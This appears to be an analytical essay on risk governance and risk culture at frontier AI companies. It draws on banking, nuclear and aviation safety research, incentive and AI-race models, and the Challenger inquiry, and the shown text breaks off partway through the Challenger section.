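# Risk culture, incentives and whether risk governance works inside AI companies

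## What risk governance and risk culture are

Risk governance is the set of roles, committees, reporting lines and rules by which a company decides which risks to take and who can stop them. Banks, airlines and nuclear operators have built up such arrangements over decades, often after a disaster. The companies that develop the most capable AI models are now also publishing safety frameworks, hiring risk officers and setting up board committees. But two firms with the same organisation chart can treat the same warning quite differently. People often attribute the difference to risk culture, the shared norms and habits that govern how people in an organisation notice, discuss and act on risk. Others think culture is the wrong explanation and point to pay, reporting lines or the lack of a regulator with the power to intervene.

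### The formal parts

Many companies use the three lines model to divide up their risk work. The first line is the people who build and sell the product, and they are responsible for its risks. The second line is the risk function, a separate staff who help the first line manage its risks and also monitor and challenge it. The third line is internal audit, which takes no part in running the business. It examines whether the whole arrangement works and tells the board of directors what it finds. Most listed companies have adopted the model, according to *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023), and it is especially common in finance. Its origins are unclear, but the Financial Services Authority, a British regulator, wrote about it in 2003, and supervisors began to recommend it in earnest after the financial crisis of 2007–2008.

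In an earlier article, Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, set out which people in an AI company would belong to each line. The first line consists of the research and product teams. Responsibility starts with the research lead in charge of a single project and rises through middle managers to the executives who run product development, such as the chief technology officer. These people test models for dangerous capabilities, train them to refuse harmful requests, and guard the model's weights (the numbers a thief would need to run a copy). They rely on the risk function for help with most of this.

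A chief risk officer is the executive who leads the risk function. Schuett wants this officer to report to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee, a small group of directors who oversee how management handles risk. The second reporting line matters because the risk officer may want to delay a launch that the chief executive supports.

Schuett uses "internal audit" to mean a team that evaluates the company's risk management, controls and governance, is independent of senior management, and reports directly to the board, usually to its audit committee. People often use the phrase more broadly, for any check that employees run on their own company's work, including tests of a model. An internal auditor in Schuett's sense would check whether the people who test a model for dangerous capabilities do it properly and whether anyone acts on the results, but she would not run the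 tests herself.

The last formal part, the frontier safety framework, is specific to AI. It is a company's published policy on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its most capable models. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. These policies typically set out which capabilities would make a model dangerous and which safeguards the company must have in place before it trains or releases a model with those capabilities. People in the three lines apply the framework's rules, dispute them and check that the company followed them.

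Schuett went through public documents in 2023 and found that the big technology companies had internal audit teams, but he found no sign that they or the smaller AI laboratories had adopted the three lines model as a whole. He also found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk in any industry. He therefore argues only that AI companies lag behind established practice in other industries, and that adopting that practice is an "obvious first step" that might not be enough.

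### One warning on its way to the board

Suppose an evaluator at an AI company is testing a model ten days before its launch. She finds that it can break into a corporate network with very little human help, which is close to a threshold in the company's framework. She writes up the result and sends it to the research lead.

The lead is responsible for both the risk and the launch date. He can pass the finding on, ask her to run the test again, or decide that the simulated network was too easy for the result to mean anything. Any of these might be an honest judgement. If he chooses the last, the people above him may never learn of the warning.

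If he passes the result on, staff in the risk function ask whether the evaluator drew out the model's full ability, whether the planned safeguards would hold, and whether the result crosses the threshold. They need enough technical skill to argue these points with the people who built the model, and they depend on those same people for most of their information. The chief risk officer then takes the result to the chief executive and the risk committee. The committee also hears from the chief executive, who may have promised the model to customers.

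Someone has to hold stop authority, the recognised power to halt or delay a training run, a release or another operation on grounds of risk. Companies can give this authority to different people or bodies. If only the chief executive has it, the risk committee can advise and the risk officer can object, but neither can stop a launch. If the committee has it too, it can stop the launch even if the chief executive wants to go ahead.

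Internal auditors work outside this route and inspect it later or on a schedule. They check how many findings the evaluators logged last year, how many reached the risk officer, and whether anyone moved a threshold after seeing a result. Schuett suggests that they could also receive reports from whistleblowers, which would give the evaluator another way to report a finding if her lead suppressed it. He also acknowledges that internal audit slows things down, that senior managers can capture it, and that its value depends on whether individual auditors can recognise a bad practice.

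### When a structure works

A risk structure works if it detects a risk, reports it to someone with the authority to stop the work, and changes the decision even when the company has something to lose by changing it. The evaluator's warning can fail at any of these points. Her test might have missed the capability. Schuett notes that dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and go undetected, so an AI company can't assume its tests will find them. The lead might have kept the result to himself. Or everyone from the lead to the board might have read her report carefully and still launched on the planned day.

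The words "when changing it is costly" matter because postponing a minor product nobody was waiting for shows very little about a company's risk governance, while postponing its main model when a competitor is about to release one shows much more. A launch that follows a warning need not be a failure, since the committee may have examined the evidence and found the danger small. The test is whether a stronger warning would have changed the decision. Outsiders can rarely tell, because they see the launches but seldom the warnings, so a long record of punctual releases is consistent with either superb risk management or none.

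### Risk culture and safety culture

The best-known official account of risk culture is the guidance for bank supervisors from the Financial Stability Board (2014), the international body that coordinates financial regulators. It directs supervisors to four things. Tone from the top is the attitude to risk that directors and executives show through their conduct. Accountability means people know which risks are theirs and have to answer for them. Open challenge means staff can dispute a decision and get a hearing, and the risk function has enough standing to do the same. Incentives are pay, promotion and the firm's other rewards. For the evaluator these are everyday facts: whether the chief executive praised the last team that shipped early, whether the lead will have to explain himself if the model causes harm, whether colleagues treat her as a nuisance, and whether the lead's bonus depends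 on the release date.

Banking supervisors became interested in risk culture because of misconduct as well as bad bets. The Financial Stability Board says that employees should first of all act legally and ethically, and it mentions fair outcomes for customers. Its summary of the guidance says weak risk culture is "often considered a root cause" of the financial crisis, while the press release states outright that it was one. The stronger claim would need evidence that banks with better risk cultures came through the crisis better than other banks in similar circumstances.

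Safety culture is the older term for much the same thing in nuclear power, aviation and other hazardous industries. A review by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 1998) traces it to a 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident by INSAG, the agency's advisory group on nuclear safety. People took up the phrase quickly but didn't agree on what it meant or how to assess it. The group tried to settle both points in INSAG-4 (IAEA, 1991). According to *From nuclear safety to railway safety culture* (Rolina, 2018), it defined safety culture as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organisations and individuals" that ensures safety issues at nuclear plants get the attention their significance warrants, "as an overriding priority". The agency later widened the definition to cover protection and safety in general, and the 2016 version in ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019) no longer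 mentions nuclear plants.

The banking guidance has no real counterpart to the word "overriding" in the nuclear definition. A bank exists to take risks, and its supervisors want it to take them knowingly. The US National Academies report *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024) similarly says that a private company weighs safety against other goals because it has to make a profit, and that an airline could be perfectly safe only by not flying. So when someone says that an AI company needs a better culture, they could mean either kind. Under the nuclear definition, the evaluator's finding would outrank the launch date, while under the banking definition the people who set the date would only have to understand the finding and answer for their choice.

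The two traditions also treat pay differently. The National Academies committee reproduces the IAEA's current list of ten traits of a sound safety culture. The traits include leaders who model safe decisions, staff who can raise concerns without fear of retaliation, and a "questioning attitude" towards anything that looks odd, but none deals with pay. The Financial Stability Board, by contrast, counts incentives as part of culture.

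That choice makes some arguments about culture hard to assess. If culture includes pay, then "culture caused the failure" may mean only that bonuses did. The nuclear definition has a similar problem with structure, since INSAG-4 lists requirements for policy and managers before those for individuals. Hopkins (2018), an Australian sociologist who studies industrial accidents, complains that many writers misuse both "culture" and "safety culture", and that nothing has improved since another researcher, Hale, wrote in 2000 that "confusion reigns". The solution is to use "culture" only for norms and habits, and to treat pay and reporting lines separately. Otherwise it makes no sense to ask which of the three matters most.

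### Culture and climate

Safety climate is what staff say in surveys about how much priority their workplace gives to safety. It is the usual measure of safety culture, but a shallow one. The National Academies committee explains why using the three levels of culture described by Edgar Schein, an influential organisational theorist. Artefacts are what a visitor can observe, such as how people talk and what gets them promoted. Espoused values are what the organisation professes in its mission statements and written policies. Shared assumptions lie underneath, and people take them so much for granted that they struggle to put them into words. At an AI company, the published safety framework belongs with the espoused values, while what everyone remembers about the last person who tried to delay a launch has more to do with the shared assumptions.

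A questionnaire measures the surface of a culture at one moment. The committee quotes an earlier National Academies report that called the resulting numbers "the least important aspect of culture assessment and change". On this view, the numbers are mainly useful for starting conversations that get closer to the underlying assumptions.

The committee's example is the office of the US Federal Aviation Administration that certifies aircraft and oversees airlines. In 2022 the office ran a general survey of organisational culture, and 30% of staff replied. They described a workplace more "passive/defensive" than senior managers wanted. But the questions were not about safety, and the committee thought it would be a considerable leap to draw conclusions about safety culture from the answers. The next year the office used a new questionnaire based on the IAEA's ten traits, and 37% replied. Officials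 interpreted the results as showing that employees felt they could speak up without fear of retribution.

The responses may not represent the whole staff, because almost two thirds did not answer, and people who fear retribution have an obvious reason to avoid such a survey, even an anonymous one. The respondents matched the workforce in their mix of managers and frontline staff, but that comparison does not distinguish frightened inspectors from contented ones. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission gets replies from 70% or more of its staff in similar surveys, so a low response rate is not inevitable.

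### Four answers

There are four serious answers to what decides whether the evaluator's warning changes the launch. They overlap in places, but a company or government would work on different things depending on which answer it accepted.

Tapestry Networks' *Developing effective and sustainable risk cultures in banks* describes bank supervisors as increasingly treating risk culture as the "ultimate test" of whether reforms to risk governance have worked. They do so with good reason, because rules cover only the cases their writers foresaw. Someone still has to notice an unforeseen case, think it worth mentioning and put up with being briefly unpopular. Every formal step in the evaluator's story also involved a judgement that no rule could fully dictate, such as whether the simulated network was realistic. People who want to know about danger will make such judgements differently from people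 who would rather not know, even if both groups comply with every procedure.

David Robinson holds a version of this view about AI. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* reports that he helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches. He resigned in 2026 and wrote in The Atlantic that the company's culture was broken. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. NDTV Profit's *Inside OpenAI’s Latest Safety Lead Exit* reports his view that the culture around AI development has to change, and that another rule or policy would not be enough. Yet he admires nuclear plants and busy airports for their "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning", as quoted in Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power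 plants*. These are at least partly matters of structure, though Robinson might say that only a company with the right culture would pay for them.

Andrew Hopkins argues in *Organising for Safety* (2019) that an organisation's culture "is determined to a large extent by its organisational structure" (quoted in SafetyAtWorkBlog's *Hopkins challenges safety culture advocates to look at structure*, 2019). Companies that want a better culture usually buy an educational campaign to win hearts and minds, which Hopkins says seldom works. He argues that decentralised companies let profit and production take precedence over safety, and the oil company BP is one of his leading cases. A safety specialist who works for a plant manager has to argue with her own boss, and after she loses a few times, she and her colleagues learn that the company puts production first. If she reports to a strong central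 office instead, they learn that the company takes safety seriously.

Hopkins also argues on practical grounds, in a working paper discussed in *Safety culture or safety behavior?*, that changing how people think is close to impossible, whereas a company can set up a structure to monitor whether people follow procedure. He suspects that talk of culture is popular with management because it doesn't require changing how the organisation is structured. HQIP's *Culture Follows Structure* applies the same reasoning to patient safety in Britain, arguing that hospital staff stay quiet because of the system they work in rather than their character.

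His remedy is a chief risk officer with the power to impose "the way we do things around here", and in Safety Solutions he has this officer report to the chief executive. A central risk office can overrule a plant manager or a research lead, but if the pressure to launch comes from the chief executive, an officer who answers only to her is in much the same position as the specialist who worked for the plant manager. Schuett's reporting line to the board is meant to close this gap.

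Even if the risk officer reports to the board, the board's members may also want the launch because the company needs the revenue. The argument from incentives is that people attend to what gets them paid and promoted. In 2015, Arndorfer and Minto examined failures of the three lines model in banks and put misaligned incentives first on their list of weaknesses. Banks had rewarded first-line staff for choosing profit when it conflicted with controlling risk. They added that risk staff were too close to the profit-seekers and could take on their attitudes.

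The full claim is that incentives explain the other two candidates, the design of the risk function and the culture. Directors who gain from speed will design a risk function that cannot cause much delay, and employees will learn the culture by watching who gets ahead. If that is right, a new reporting line or a better speech from the chief executive will lose its effect within a year or two unless the rewards change too. The view does not easily explain people who act against their own interest, as Robinson seems to have done when he gave up his job. A defender would reply that people like him leave, and that the incentives suit those who stay.

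Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who served on OpenAI's board until November 2023, argued in The Economist in May 2024 that AI companies cannot reliably govern themselves under pressure to make a profit, so governments have to regulate them. Their experience strengthens the argument, because OpenAI's board had about as much formal stop authority as a company can give its directors. It answered to a charitable mission, had no duty to maximise investors' returns and could dismiss the chief executive. On this view, a company can repair its culture, structure and pay, but the repairs will last only until they become too expensive, because whoever made them can undo them. Holding a company to its own rules therefore requires someone outside it, whom it cannot dismiss or win over with money.

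The record of older industries does not clearly favor either this answer or Hopkins's. HQIP credits aviation, nuclear power and rail with large reductions in harm after they built safety management into their formal structure, but it also notes that regulators made those structures compulsory. The structures, the regulation or both may have reduced the harm. In the United States, the leading AI companies are for now bound mostly by their own promises. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* reports that six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have promised the White House to "self-police" their AI development. It also reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, pointed to civil and criminal liability for harm done by rogue agents. Such liability would be a form of outside enforcement, though it would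 apply after the damage was done.

Regulators can fail as organisations too. According to the National Academies committee, before the Fukushima disaster of 2011 Japan's nuclear regulator lacked independence from the industry, had too few staff and too little technical competence, grew complacent, and was unwilling or unable to act decisively on credible warnings. A government that wants to enforce safety at AI companies would have to build an agency that does better, and that agency would hire from the same small pool of experts as the companies it oversees.

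## How a risk function can exist and still not work

The evaluator's company can have a published framework, an internal audit team and a chief risk officer who reports to the board, and the evaluator's warning can still make no difference to the launch. This can happen without anyone breaking a rule or meaning harm. Researchers have described at least five ways it can happen, most of them before any AI company had a risk officer, and those researchers would not all recommend the same fix.

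### Paying one person for two jobs

The research lead has to ship the model and also manage its risks. The company can easily tell whether he shipped on time, but it can hardly tell how well he looked for problems, because a careful search and a careless one produce the same report when neither finds anything. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines what happens when an employer pays for the measurable part of a job and the same employee also has duties that the employer can't measure.

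Their main example is a teacher whose school pays her by her students' test scores. She will spend more time on the basic skills in the tests and less on curiosity or clear writing. They mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave her geography classes answers to the statewide tests to raise her own rating. When a job has several parts, a bonus for one of them draws attention away from the rest, as well as making people work harder, which is its only effect in the ordinary economic account.

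The numbers that follow are an illustration and do not come from the paper, though they use its general set-up. Let e₁ be the lead's effort on shipping and e₂ his effort on risk work. His effort costs him

½(e₁² + e₂²) + γe₁e₂, with γ = 0.5.

The squared terms mean that each extra hour on a task is more tiring than the last. The γ term means that effort on either task makes the other more tiring, as happens when both have to fit into the same week. The lead receives a reward of b₁ for each unit of shipping effort and b₂ for each unit of risk work. He adds effort to each task until the reward for a little more equals its cost, so that b₁ = e₁ + γe₂ and b₂ = e₂ + γe₁. Solving for risk work gives

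e₂ = (b₂ − γb₁) / (1 − γ²).

In the formula for the lead's risk work, the reward for shipping has a minus sign, so raising it reduces that work. If the rewards for shipping and risk work are both 0.6, he puts 0.4 into each task. If the company then raises only the shipping reward, to 1.0, his shipping effort more than doubles, to 0.93, and his risk work falls to 0.13, though nobody has told him to care less about it. At a shipping reward of 1.2, he would stop doing risk work altogether.

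The reward b₂ can include the respect of colleagues or the lead's own wish to do the job properly, as well as money. If a norm that values risk work adds 0.4 to b₂ while the shipping reward stays at 1.0, his risk work rises to 0.67, which is more than he did before the company raised the bonus. A cash bonus of 0.4 for risk work would have the same effect, but the company can't measure risk work well enough to pay one.

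Since the company can't measure risk work, it can only encourage it through pay by paying less for the tasks that compete with it. Under Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, with the costs above and ignoring luck in the measurements, the best shipping bonus equals the value to the company of a little more shipping minus half the value of a little more risk work. If the company values both at 1, it should pay a bonus of 0.5. If it values risk work more than twice as highly as shipping, the formula gives a negative bonus. They also prove that when both tasks draw on a single pool of attention and the job is worthless without the unmeasured one, the best contract is a flat salary with no bonus.

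Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy work up to a point and, within that range, will divide their time as the employer prefers. In older models, a person on a flat salary would do nothing. So a flat salary works only if the employee already has some motive other than pay.

The result also depends on γ. If γ were zero, the shipping bonus would have no effect on risk work. γ could be negative if the tests that catch dangerous behaviour also catch the bugs that delay a release, and the bonus would then increase risk work. Ten days before a launch, when everyone is short of time, γ is probably positive.

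Holmstrom and Milgrom show that an employer who can divide work between two people should give one the tasks that are hardest to measure and the other the tasks that are easiest, and save strong bonuses for the second. This is an economic case for a separate risk function on flat pay. The evidence they cite comes from sales. Electronics firms tended to employ their own salespeople, instead of using independent agents, where individual sales were hard to measure. Managers of company-owned fast-food restaurants typically had no bonus on sales or profits, while franchisees running near-identical restaurants kept at least 90% of their sales. These patterns fit the theory, but we can learn little from them about dangerous products. Some duties also can't be separated this way. A research lead decides many times a week whether to spend another hour on an odd result, and can't hand that decision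 to the risk function.

### A risk manager with a veto

A separate risk function can work only if the people who build and sell the company's products pay attention to it. *Financial Risk Management* (Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, 2009) examines when traders would stop doing so.

In their model, a trader picks one of two assets, and a risk manager approves or refuses the purchase. Each asset pays off in one of two equally likely situations and loses money in the other. The assets are worth the same on average, but the risky one has larger gains and losses. The trader shares in gains but not losses, so she prefers the risky asset. Before she chooses, both see a signal of which asset will pay off, which is correct with probability p. The risk manager then learns how much of the bank's scarce capital the purchase would tie up. He approves if his expected reward from the asset's success is greater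 than that cost.

The hard case comes when the signal favours the safe asset. If the trader proposes the risky one anyway, the manager will probably refuse. But if he lets it through and the signal was wrong, she makes a great deal of money. She therefore proposes the safe asset only if

p · F(p·h₂) · g₂ > (1 − p) · F((1 − p)·h₁) · g₁.

Here g is the trader's reward when an asset pays off, h is the manager's, and the subscripts 1 and 2 mark the risky and the safe asset. F(x) is the chance that the capital cost is below x. Each side is the chance that the asset pays off, times the chance that the manager approves it, times the trader's reward.

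Suppose, again for illustration, that the signal is right 70% of the time, that the manager gets a flat 0.5 when either asset succeeds, and that capital costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. He then approves the safe asset 35% of the time and the risky one 15% of the time. The trader follows the signal as long as the risky asset pays her less than about 5.4 times as much as the safe one. If the manager approved everything, she would follow it only when the risky asset paid less than 2.3 times as much. An independent risk manager therefore helps by changing what the trader proposes.

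If a new bonus scheme raises her reward above 5.4 times, she proposes the risky asset every time. The manager still has his veto and uses it more often. When the signal favours the safe asset, he now refuses 85% of her proposals, up from 65%, and his overall refusal rate rises from 65% to 75%. But he no longer influences what she proposes. A long record of refusals can therefore be a sign that a risk function has stopped working.

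Landier and colleagues show that the manager also loses influence when he shares in the gains. If the risky asset's success pays him twice as much as the safe asset's, the trader's limit in the example drops from 5.4 to 2.7. A risk officer whose wealth is mainly in her company's shares would be in a similar position. The manager's influence also falls when assets are riskier or signals are weaker. If his pay is flat but the signal is right only 60% of the time, the limit is 2.25. AI companies often have much less evidence to rely on than a bank does. The evaluator, for example, could not be sure that her simulated network was realistic.

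The trader may also be able to offer the manager a favour, such as help getting a better-paid job on the trading side. Suppose the risky asset pays her four times as much as the safe one, so that without favours she would follow the signal. If she can promise him something worth a little over 0.5 in return for approval, his approval rate for the risky asset rises from 15% to about 68%, and proposing it becomes her best choice. The paper mentions Jérôme Kerviel, the trader whose bets cost the French bank Société Générale about €5 billion. He had moved up from the back office, and the bank's inquiry found signs of collusion with a middle-office employee. One case can't show how common this is. The mechanism doesn't require a bribe, since a risk analyst who hopes to join the research team next year already has a reason to be agreeable.

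The proposed remedy is to charge more capital for a purchase that goes against the signal. In the example, a surcharge of 0.15 would stop the manager from ever approving one. Some surcharge always works in the model, but somebody has to set it using honest information. By its own account, the Swiss bank UBS passed its cheap funding on to its traders without adjusting for the risks they took.

In the model, nobody can overrule or dismiss the risk manager, and the trader has no chief executive to appeal to. A risk officer at an AI company could lose her influence in the ways described here, and she could also be overruled or dismissed.

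### Structure for an audience

Both models assume that the company wants its risk work to succeed. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) doubted that organisations set up many of their departments with that aim. They were thinking mostly of schools, hospitals and government offices.

Meyer and Rowan argue that governments, courts, investors and the public come to expect any proper organisation to have certain departments and procedures. An organisation that adopts them gains legitimacy and money and is more likely to survive, whether or not they improve its work. But the expected rules are general, while the work varies from case to case, and rules from different sources contradict each other. Managers who enforced them all strictly would slow the work down and create a public record of failures, but dropping the rules would lose them outside support.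 So they keep the formal structure without making the work follow it, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling.

A risk function that exists but does not work has some recognisable signs. Managers delegate to professionals and do not look closely at what they do. Goals become vague, and people count activity instead of results. A hospital, for example, reports how many patients it treated instead of how many it cured. At an AI company, the equivalent might be the number of evaluations run before a launch. Staff settle contradictions in the official rules among themselves, and the organisation values people who get along with others. Everyone assumes that everyone else is competent and sincere, which Meyer and Rowan call the logic of confidence. They write that this confidence is "in no way fraudulent". When the official rules do not fit the work, trusting people may be the most reasonable way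 to get their best efforts.

Decoupling is more likely where outsiders can't judge the product. Customers and governments can inspect a car, but they have a much harder time telling whether a school has taught its graduates well. An AI model is easy to judge in some ways and hard in others. A programmer can tell within an hour whether it writes good code, but hardly any customer could tell whether it would help somebody attack a power grid. On this reasoning, an AI company would manage performance closely and catastrophic risk loosely. Meyer and Rowan predict that organisations that copy their form from a common source will have similar structures but varied practice, so AI companies would be expected to publish similar safety frameworks and still differ a good deal in practice.

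Internal audit may not solve this problem. Meyer and Rowan expect organisations to turn inspection into a ceremony too, because real inspection offends people by questioning their good faith and uncovers deviations that damage the organisation's legitimacy. Schuett's internal auditor might confirm that staff had filed every evaluation report on time without asking whether anyone had acted on one.

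The theory is hard to test, though. Meyer and Rowan support it with well-chosen examples, but they give outsiders no way to tell a risk department kept for show from one so effective that nobody proposes a reckless launch.

### Drift towards the boundary

A risk function can also be set up in good faith, work well at first, and then gradually weaken. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) explains how this happens, drawing on decades of research by Denmark's Risø National Laboratory into industrial accidents.

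Jens Rasmussen pictures people at work as moving within a space that has three boundaries. The company fails financially if they cross the first, the workload becomes unbearable if they cross the second, and accidents happen if they cross the third. People have a good deal of freedom inside the space, because no instruction covers every detail of a job, and they keep trying small variations. Managers push them away from financial failure, towards cheaper ways of working, and their own wish to save effort pushes them away from overload. Both pressures move them closer to the accident boundary, and they will probably reach it unless something pushes back.

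Hazardous industries use several layers of defence so that one failure does not cause an accident, but this also means that a weakened layer has no visible effect. Suppose three independent checks each miss one dangerous model in ten, so that together they let through one in a thousand. Each team then trims its own check to save time, trusting the other two, until each check misses one in five. Now eight in a thousand get through. Nobody notices the eightfold increase, because almost every launch still goes well and each team sees only the small change to its own check.

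Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987. He traced decisions about the ship's design, the harbours, the cargo, passenger numbers, the timetable and the crew's working patterns. People in different departments had each made a sensible saving, and none of them could see the combined effect. He thought that if someone had prevented the final mistake, a different one would have set off the accident later. Inquiries into disasters often describe a related process, the normalisation of deviance, in which people see warning signs and gradually accept them as normal because nothing bad has happened yet. In Rasmussen's account, there may be no warning sign that any one person could see.

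He says that court reports on Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl show this kind of drift under pressure to cut costs. But all four were disasters, and courts don't write reports on companies that faced the same pressure and had no accident. We therefore can't use these cases to estimate how often drift ends badly or how many companies resist it.

Rasmussen saw limits to the usual remedies. A campaign for safety culture pushes people back from the boundary, but only while somebody keeps it up, and he expected that effort never to end. If engineers widen the safety margin, people tend to use up the extra room, for instance by driving faster in cars with better brakes. More rules do not help much either, since people practically never follow them to the letter, which is why civil servants can go on strike by following the rules. After an accident, investigators can nearly always find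 someone who broke a rule, and they blame human error.

He preferred to show people where the boundary lies and let them learn to work near it. This makes sense for a power station or a chemical plant, where engineers can calculate much of what would have to go wrong for an accident to happen. For loosely structured work, he admitted that finding the boundary was still a research problem, and it remains one for AI companies. A capability threshold in a safety framework is an attempt to draw a visible line, but it gives staff little guidance if the company can redraw it whenever a model comes close.

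### A race between careful companies

None of this explains why a company would be in such a hurry. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) proposes an explanation in which every company takes disaster seriously but still skimps on safety.

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random level of capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 for no precautions and 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest c − s wins, so taking more precautions puts a team at a disadvantage. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 values a rival's success as much as its own, while a team with e = 1 thinks it is as bad as a disaster.

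In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If n teams choose the same s, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But it also adds ε to the chance of disaster in the 1/n of cases in which it wins. Teams gain by cutting safety until the gain equals the loss, which happens at s = μ/(en), or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and full enmity (e = 1), both choose s = 0.5, knowing that this gives a 50% chance of disaster.

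Now suppose one team gets a board that insists on complete safety, while the other stays at 0.5. In the model, the careful team's chance of winning falls from 50% to 12.5%. The chance of disaster falls only to about 44%, because the less careful team now usually wins. If both teams chose complete safety, each would still win half the time and there would be no disaster. A perfect risk function inside one company would not produce that outcome, and a risk officer who shared her company's goals and calculated correctly would recommend 0.5.

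Armstrong and colleagues find that greater enmity raises the danger and that adding teams usually raises it too. They were surprised to find that more information also raises it. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas, when μ = 2, which makes differences in capability matter more than they did above.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
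|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

A team has a reason to gamble if it knows it is weak, or to cut corners if it is leading and sees a rival close behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people race while choosing between safe and unsafe development, and those who were behind took more risks. This fits the model fairly well, although falling behind during a race is not quite the same as starting it with little ability.

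The finding about information is less secure. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a study by Fudenberg and Koh (2026) of two firms that repeatedly choose how fast to advance. The study found that hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace. The results probably differ because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model choose only once and have no agreement to keep. Firms that want to hold each other to a slower pace need to see what their rivals are doing. Fudenberg and Koh also found that a high enough risk rules out perpetual racing, which is more hopeful than the 2013 model would suggest.

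Other economists have asked why firms don't wait. In standard investment theory, firms have more reason to delay when a mistake would do more harm. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) points out that a large prize for being first makes waiting less valuable, and that an AI catastrophe would harm the losers of the race as well as the winner. A firm that waits gives up the prize and may suffer the catastrophe anyway.

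*Risk Management Failures* (Bouvard and Lee, 2016) shows how competition can lead financial firms to abandon risk checks. In the model, firms race to reach trading opportunities first, and checking the risks costs more when time is short. When one firm drops its checks to move faster, the others have less time, so their checks cost more and they may all drop them. Each firm acts sensibly given what the others do, but they all end up worse off.

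The race model leaves out much that could slow a real company down, including regulators and customers who would pay more for a safer product. In the model, precautions can only hurt a team's position in the race. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) says that the market, or fear of costly regulation, may give companies some profit motive to be safe, but that fierce competition could outweigh it. To judge which is stronger in practice, we need to look at what companies have done when safety was expensive.

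### Conflicting repairs

This research gives boards conflicting advice. Holmstrom and Milgrom would have a board cut the shipping bonus or move the risk work to people on flat salaries. Landier and colleagues also want a separate risk manager, who has no stake in the gains and can penalise reckless proposals. But Rasmussen thought the traditional separate safety organisation became obsolete once the law set goals and left the details to companies, because safety then belongs in every manager's ordinary decisions. Meyer and Rowan give another reason to doubt separation, which is that a separate department is easy to keep out of the work. Hopkins, who favours a powerful central risk office, would disagree with both.

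Part of this disagreement comes from considering different kinds of work. A company can give a distinct task, such as testing a finished model for dangerous capabilities, to separate testers on a flat salary. But it can't hand over the lead's daily judgement about which odd results deserve attention, so for that work it has to rely on a smaller bonus or a stronger norm. If Rasmussen is right about campaigns, someone will have to maintain that norm for as long as the pressure lasts.

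In the race model, each of these repairs reduces the company's lead, so the remedy has to cover its competitors too. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, joint projects and agreements between teams, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* argues for cooperation between companies on safety research. A government could also impose the same rules on every company, but in Meyer and Rowan's account, outside rules lead organisations to build structures for show. A law requiring every AI company to have a risk officer would be easy to enforce, but companies could comply without changing any of their launches. A law setting how safe the models must be would be harder to satisfy in that way, but the government would need a way to judge whether the models met the standard.

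None of the five works measures how large its effect is. Rasmussen's diagram has no scale, and Meyer and Rowan's propositions have no numbers. The economic models show which way behaviour moves when pay or competition changes, and the percentages in the race model depend on the inputs chosen. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* estimates the size of several racing effects, but from a calibrated model rather than observations of companies. In the pay example, the norm more than offset a bonus increase of 0.4 because the illustration set the norm's value at 0.4. The theory doesn't establish whether the respect of a research lead's colleagues is worth a month's salary to him or a year's, and experiments on pay and audit have only begun to provide such figures.

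## What inquiries found after disasters and bank failures

Public inquiries can sometimes show how a real warning gets lost, which economic models can't. Investigators can demand memos, phone records and sworn testimony that an organisation would never otherwise release. Six cases are especially well documented, four from hazardous engineering and two from banking. In all six, the organisation already employed people to catch the danger, and somebody saw trouble coming. The investigators gave different explanations for why that wasn't enough.

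### The night before Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the two solid rocket boosters, where rubber O-rings should have sealed it in. The standard account is the *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, published that June by the Rogers Commission, which former secretary of state William Rogers chaired.

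NASA had an elaborate procedure for deciding whether a shuttle was fit to fly. Contractors certified their parts in writing to project managers at NASA's field centres. The project managers reported to the programme manager, Arnold Aldrich, who reported to Jesse Moore at headquarters. A management team took over for the last 48 hours before launch and asked everyone to report any new problems. NASA also kept a list of critical parts, and since December 1982 it had placed the booster joint in the most serious category, for parts with no backup whose failure could destroy the vehicle.

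NASA's safety staff were much weaker than the procedure. The Marshall Space Flight Center managed the boosters, and its head of reliability and quality reported to the director who oversaw the development of shuttle hardware. At headquarters, the chief engineer was responsible for safety across the agency and had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. After many hours of testimony, the commissioners realised that no witness had mentioned the safety staff.

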